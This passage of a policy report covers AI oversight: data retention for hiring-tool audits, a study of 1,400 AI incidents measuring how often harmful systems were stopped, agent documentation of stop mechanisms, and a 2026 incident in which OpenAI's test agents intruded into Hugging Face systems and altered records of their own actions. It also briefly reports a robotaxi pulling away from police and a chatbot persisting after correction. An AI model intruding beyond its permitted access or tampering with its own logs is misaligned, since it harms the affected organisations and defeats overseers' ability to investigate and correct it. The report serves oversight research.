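The simplest approach is a short retention period with exceptions. The employer deletes records on a fixed date, but a complaint or incident automatically stops the deletion of relevant records. This fails when the first complaint arrives after the deletion, so the retention period should be at least as long as applicants have to bring a claim.

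Restricting access to the data protects applicants while the employer still holds it. An auditor investigating bias needs to browse old scores, but a recruiter does not. The system should log who opens the records, or the employer cannot tell whether staff obey the restriction.

Pseudonyms allow auditors to study patterns without learning who the applicants are. The log identifies each person by a number, and a separate file, which few people can open, links the numbers to names. This offers little protection if the log also stores the full CV, because a list of past jobs can also identify someone. The log could instead store a digital fingerprint of the CV, a short code calculated from the file. If the applicant later produces the same file, an auditor can confirm that it is the one the tool scored. But if nobody has kept the file, the auditor cannot run it through the tool again.

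Checking for ethnic bias is harder because it may require data on ethnicity, which European law protects especially strictly. The amended AI Act allows providers and employers to use such data only where strictly necessary. They must use pseudonyms or similar protection, control and document access, share the data with nobody else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Deletion removes evidence of the bias, but an employer can preserve much of that evidence by keeping totals, such as how many applicants from each group the tool passed, as long as the groups are too large to identify individuals.

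## How often harmful AI systems are stopped: a study of 1,400 incidents

Perez, who found binding stop requirements in only seven of forty laws, standards and company policies, also tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped. He studied 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. In about 80% of the incidents he analysed, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not exist, usually nobody had the authority to order one, although for autonomous systems the technology was usually lacking.

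### How the study worked

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, dating from 2003 onwards. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions for the other 1,400. For each incident, he gave both models the database's summary and the same set of up to eight reports. Neither model had access to the other's answers.

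The models answered three main questions:

1. Was the AI system central to the harm? Perez dropped 187 incidents in which it was only incidental, which left 1,213.
2. What stopped the system? The options were a technical cutoff inside it, a private organisation's decision, a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider, a court order, a government order, or nothing.
3. Could something have stopped it? A stop could be available and used, available but not used, possible but absent, or impossible even in principle. If it was possible but absent, Perez's data also record whether technology or authority was missing.

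A stop counted as "available" if somebody was able to use it, whether it was a switch or a legal power. The models also labelled the kind of harm and how autonomous the system was. Perez calls a system *agentic* if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. This includes self-driving cars but not automatic emergency braking.

When the models disagreed, Perez decided some cases himself and settled others with six fixed rules. He resolved the remaining cases against his own thesis by counting a doubtful stop as a stop. Resolving them the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

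Perez registered his hypotheses, questions and procedure for disagreements in a public archive on 1 July 2026. This prevented him from adjusting the procedure to suit the final results, but the protection was incomplete because both models had finished coding by then and he had already reviewed their disagreements on 200 incidents. He had fixed the questions before the coding began.

### Who stops AI systems

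| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private organisation's decision | 76 | 6.3% |
| A government order | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Technical cutoffs, which are closest to what people mean by a kill switch, were the rarest kind of stop. Institutions made 209 of the 241 stops. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it produced racist messages. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

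Most of the 41 court orders were based on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law. Only 13 came from private claims, including the 2020 case in which an Italian court found that Deliveroo's ranking of its riders was discriminatory.

These figures probably understate how often technical cutoffs work. A cutoff that acts early enough prevents the harm, so there is usually nothing to report. If Citigroup's fixed limits had caught all of the mistaken share order in 2022, few people outside the bank would have heard of it. Regulators and courts, by contrast, usually step in after a harm has become public. The database accepts near misses but does not label them, so nobody can calculate how many successful stops it contains.

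The 80% figure has the same weakness, because a catalogue of failures will contain few systems that someone stopped in time. The figure also depends on what counts as a stop. Perez does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, so a security robot that ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016 is recorded as "no stop", although the mall took its robots out of service within days. Yet Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 counts as a stop, although it came after a pedestrian had died in Tempe. Perez may have had a reason to treat the two differently, but a small change in the rule could move many incidents from one group to the other.

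### Missing authority and missing technology

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a way to stop it could have been in place but was not. Nobody had the authority to stop the system in 506 of these, and the technology to do so was missing in 126.

Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions, although critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial bias. Stopping it would have required no engineering, since a judge can decide without the score. But no institution had the job of reviewing the program and suspending or withdrawing it, and the courts that heard challenges let its use continue. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, only attached cautionary limits.

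In 846 of the 972 incidents (87%), technology was not the obstacle. Either nobody used an available stop, or nobody had the authority to order one. This is evidence that a lack of technical mechanisms is not the main reason oversight fails. Better shutdown mechanisms do not help if a system's owner has no reason to use them and nobody else can require it.

All 1,213 incidents could in principle have been stopped. This result is not very informative, because Perez counts a stop as possible even if somebody would first have had to invent the technology or pass the law needed for it.

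How often harmful systems are stopped varies with their autonomy. We can also subtract Perez's published figures to find how often an available stop went unused.

| | Non-agentic tools | Systems that assist a human decision | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| A stop was available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
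| Technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |

The technology to stop the system was missing in a quarter of the incidents with agentic systems, compared with 8% of those with non-agentic tools. Among the agentic incidents with no available way to stop the system, 30 lacked the technology and 5 lacked the authority. The pattern was similar for physical harm, where technology was missing in 51 cases and authority in 13.

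The likely reason is speed, since a court order cannot arrive in the second before a car hits someone and only a mechanism in the car can prevent the collision. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky, killing the driver. The car had brakes but could not detect the trailer in time. The robot at the mall had the same problem. In such cases, the system often has a way to stop but lacks a reliable signal that something is wrong.

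Of the 51 physical-harm cases with missing technology, 18 involved chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice. Vehicles accounted for 15 and robots for 9.

The study supports the case for technical mechanisms in autonomous systems. A regulator's power to order a stop achieves little if the builder has provided no way to carry it out. So Perez wants the law to require the companies that control an agent's components to maintain the means to stop it. Where an agent controls physical equipment, he would also require a manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge.

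But the table also shows that, even among agentic systems, unused stops were more common than missing technology. Nobody stopped 82 of the 120 systems, although a stop was available in 47 of those cases (57%). Cruise's managers had this option in October 2023, but they kept their robotaxis on the road after engineers had asked about withdrawing them. Better mechanisms would prevent some incidents with autonomous systems, but in many others the operator could already stop the system and needed a clearer signal or a stronger reason to act.

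Agentic systems were also the most likely to be halted, at 32%, compared with 23% for assistive systems and 18% for non-agentic tools. The pattern holds when Perez accounts for the type of harm. He leaves open whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or whether these machines pose greater risks. Another possible explanation is that a robotaxi has a known operator, whose permit an agency can suspend, while the person who made a deepfake may be anonymous.

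Only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political subject in unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Such cases may become more common as companies deploy more agents. The data end in May 2026, so they exclude several serious incidents with agents that summer.

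### How reliable the coding is

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of the incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is very common, because two coders who mostly answer "nothing" will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

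Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. These values imply chance agreement of about 63% and 41%:

what stopped the system: (0.80 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46

feasibility: (0.60 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.32

The first value is moderate and the second is low. In the last of three trial rounds, agreement on what stopped the system had reached a kappa of 0.77, so the rules seem to have worked less well on the full range of incidents.

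Much of the disagreement about feasibility concerned operators who could have switched off their own system but had no duty to do so. One coder may count such a stop as available, while another may count it as absent because nobody could compel the operator to use it. The models' codes differed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. The division into 340 and 632 is therefore approximate, but in these operator cases the technology to stop the system existed, whichever group they fall into.

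The finding that most systems went unstopped is more reliable. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop. However, two models can make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in 5. He had deliberately chosen harder cases, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower than one in five.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is the least certain of the main results. Perez has no measure of agreement for it. It also depends on how the coding instructions handled deepfakes and other AI-generated content that people spread through online platforms. Whenever a stop for such content was absent, the instructions automatically counted authority as the missing element.

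Perez tested part of this convention by reclassifying 78 cases that one of his six rules had settled. But the models cited the convention far more often. Of the 506 cases of missing authority, Claude cited it in 331 and Codex in 322, including 249 where both did. The last two rows below show the results of stricter tests on these published counts.

| Treatment of AI-generated content | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
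|---|---|---|---|
| Perez's count | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| Count the 78 cases settled by his rule as technical | 428 | 204 | 68% |
| Count the 249 cases in which both models cited the convention as technical | 257 | 375 | 41% |
| Leave out the 404 cases in which at least one model cited it | 102 | 126 | 45% |

The stricter tests probably go too far, because the models might have found authority missing in many of these cases even without the convention. Perez also identified the citations by searching for certain phrases, which is imprecise.

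There is also a good argument for the convention. A platform can remove a fake image once somebody reports it, and often the only thing missing is a duty to do so. In May 2025, the US Congress created such a duty for intimate images published without the subject's consent. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, which they can do with existing technology. But no technology can reliably screen out harmful fakes before publication, as Perez acknowledges in the coding instructions, and thousands of people may have seen an image by the time it is removed 48 hours later.

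The study therefore shows that missing authority is a common problem, but not that it is four times as common as missing technology. Even if all 249 cases in the third row count as technical, technology was the obstacle in 375 (39%) of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped.

The reversal for agentic systems hardly depends on the deepfake convention, but it rests on 35 incidents, and Perez did not plan this comparison in advance. The models agreed less about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it, so he settled the contested cases himself. Still, 13 of the 30 cases of missing technology would have to be misclassified for missing authority to be the more common problem.

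### What today's agents document

Only 6 of those 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of agent that companies are now adopting for office work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent general-purpose agents as it stood at the end of 2025. These agents included chat assistants that can use tools, agents that operate web browsers, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

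| What the documentation describes | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented stop | 4 |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Only a summary of its reasoning | 6 |
| No monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |

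The four agents without a documented stop were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms let a customer stop an agent only by halting all of its agents or withdrawing the deployment. A company with one faulty agent would have to interrupt all the others, which gives its staff a reason to hesitate.

Monitoring matters most for agents that no person starts. On six of the business platforms, an event such as an incoming email can start an agent, which then completes its task without human involvement. HubSpot requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. If nobody is watching and the platform keeps no detailed record, the customer may first hear of a mistake from the person it affected.

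Browser agents can also be hard to interrupt. Users of Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent could not easily step in between sending a request and the end of the task. Four other browser agents paused for approval before risky actions such as logging in or paying, and three command-line agents for developers did so before editing files or running commands.

Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the agents, so a documented stop may not work, and some agents may have stops that are not documented. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. Some products have probably changed in the year since. Documentation still matters, because employees in an emergency can only use a stop they know about.

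### An investigation with records to work from

After OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, investigators had unusually good records. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and used AI to reconstruct the events from its log within hours, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Four days after that disclosure, OpenAI traced the agents to its own test (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). It then asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts and access to staff. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their task covered only 7 to 13 July, and the agents had altered some records of their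 own actions, which supports Perez's advice to keep essential records where an agent cannot reach them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI*, METR says a thorough investigation would also require running the models, reading complete transcripts and searching the training data. A policy expert quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face should be* (2026) said the public would be furious if a plane manufacturer limited a crash inquiry in this way. The article calls for a regulator that can compel AI companies to hand over evidence.
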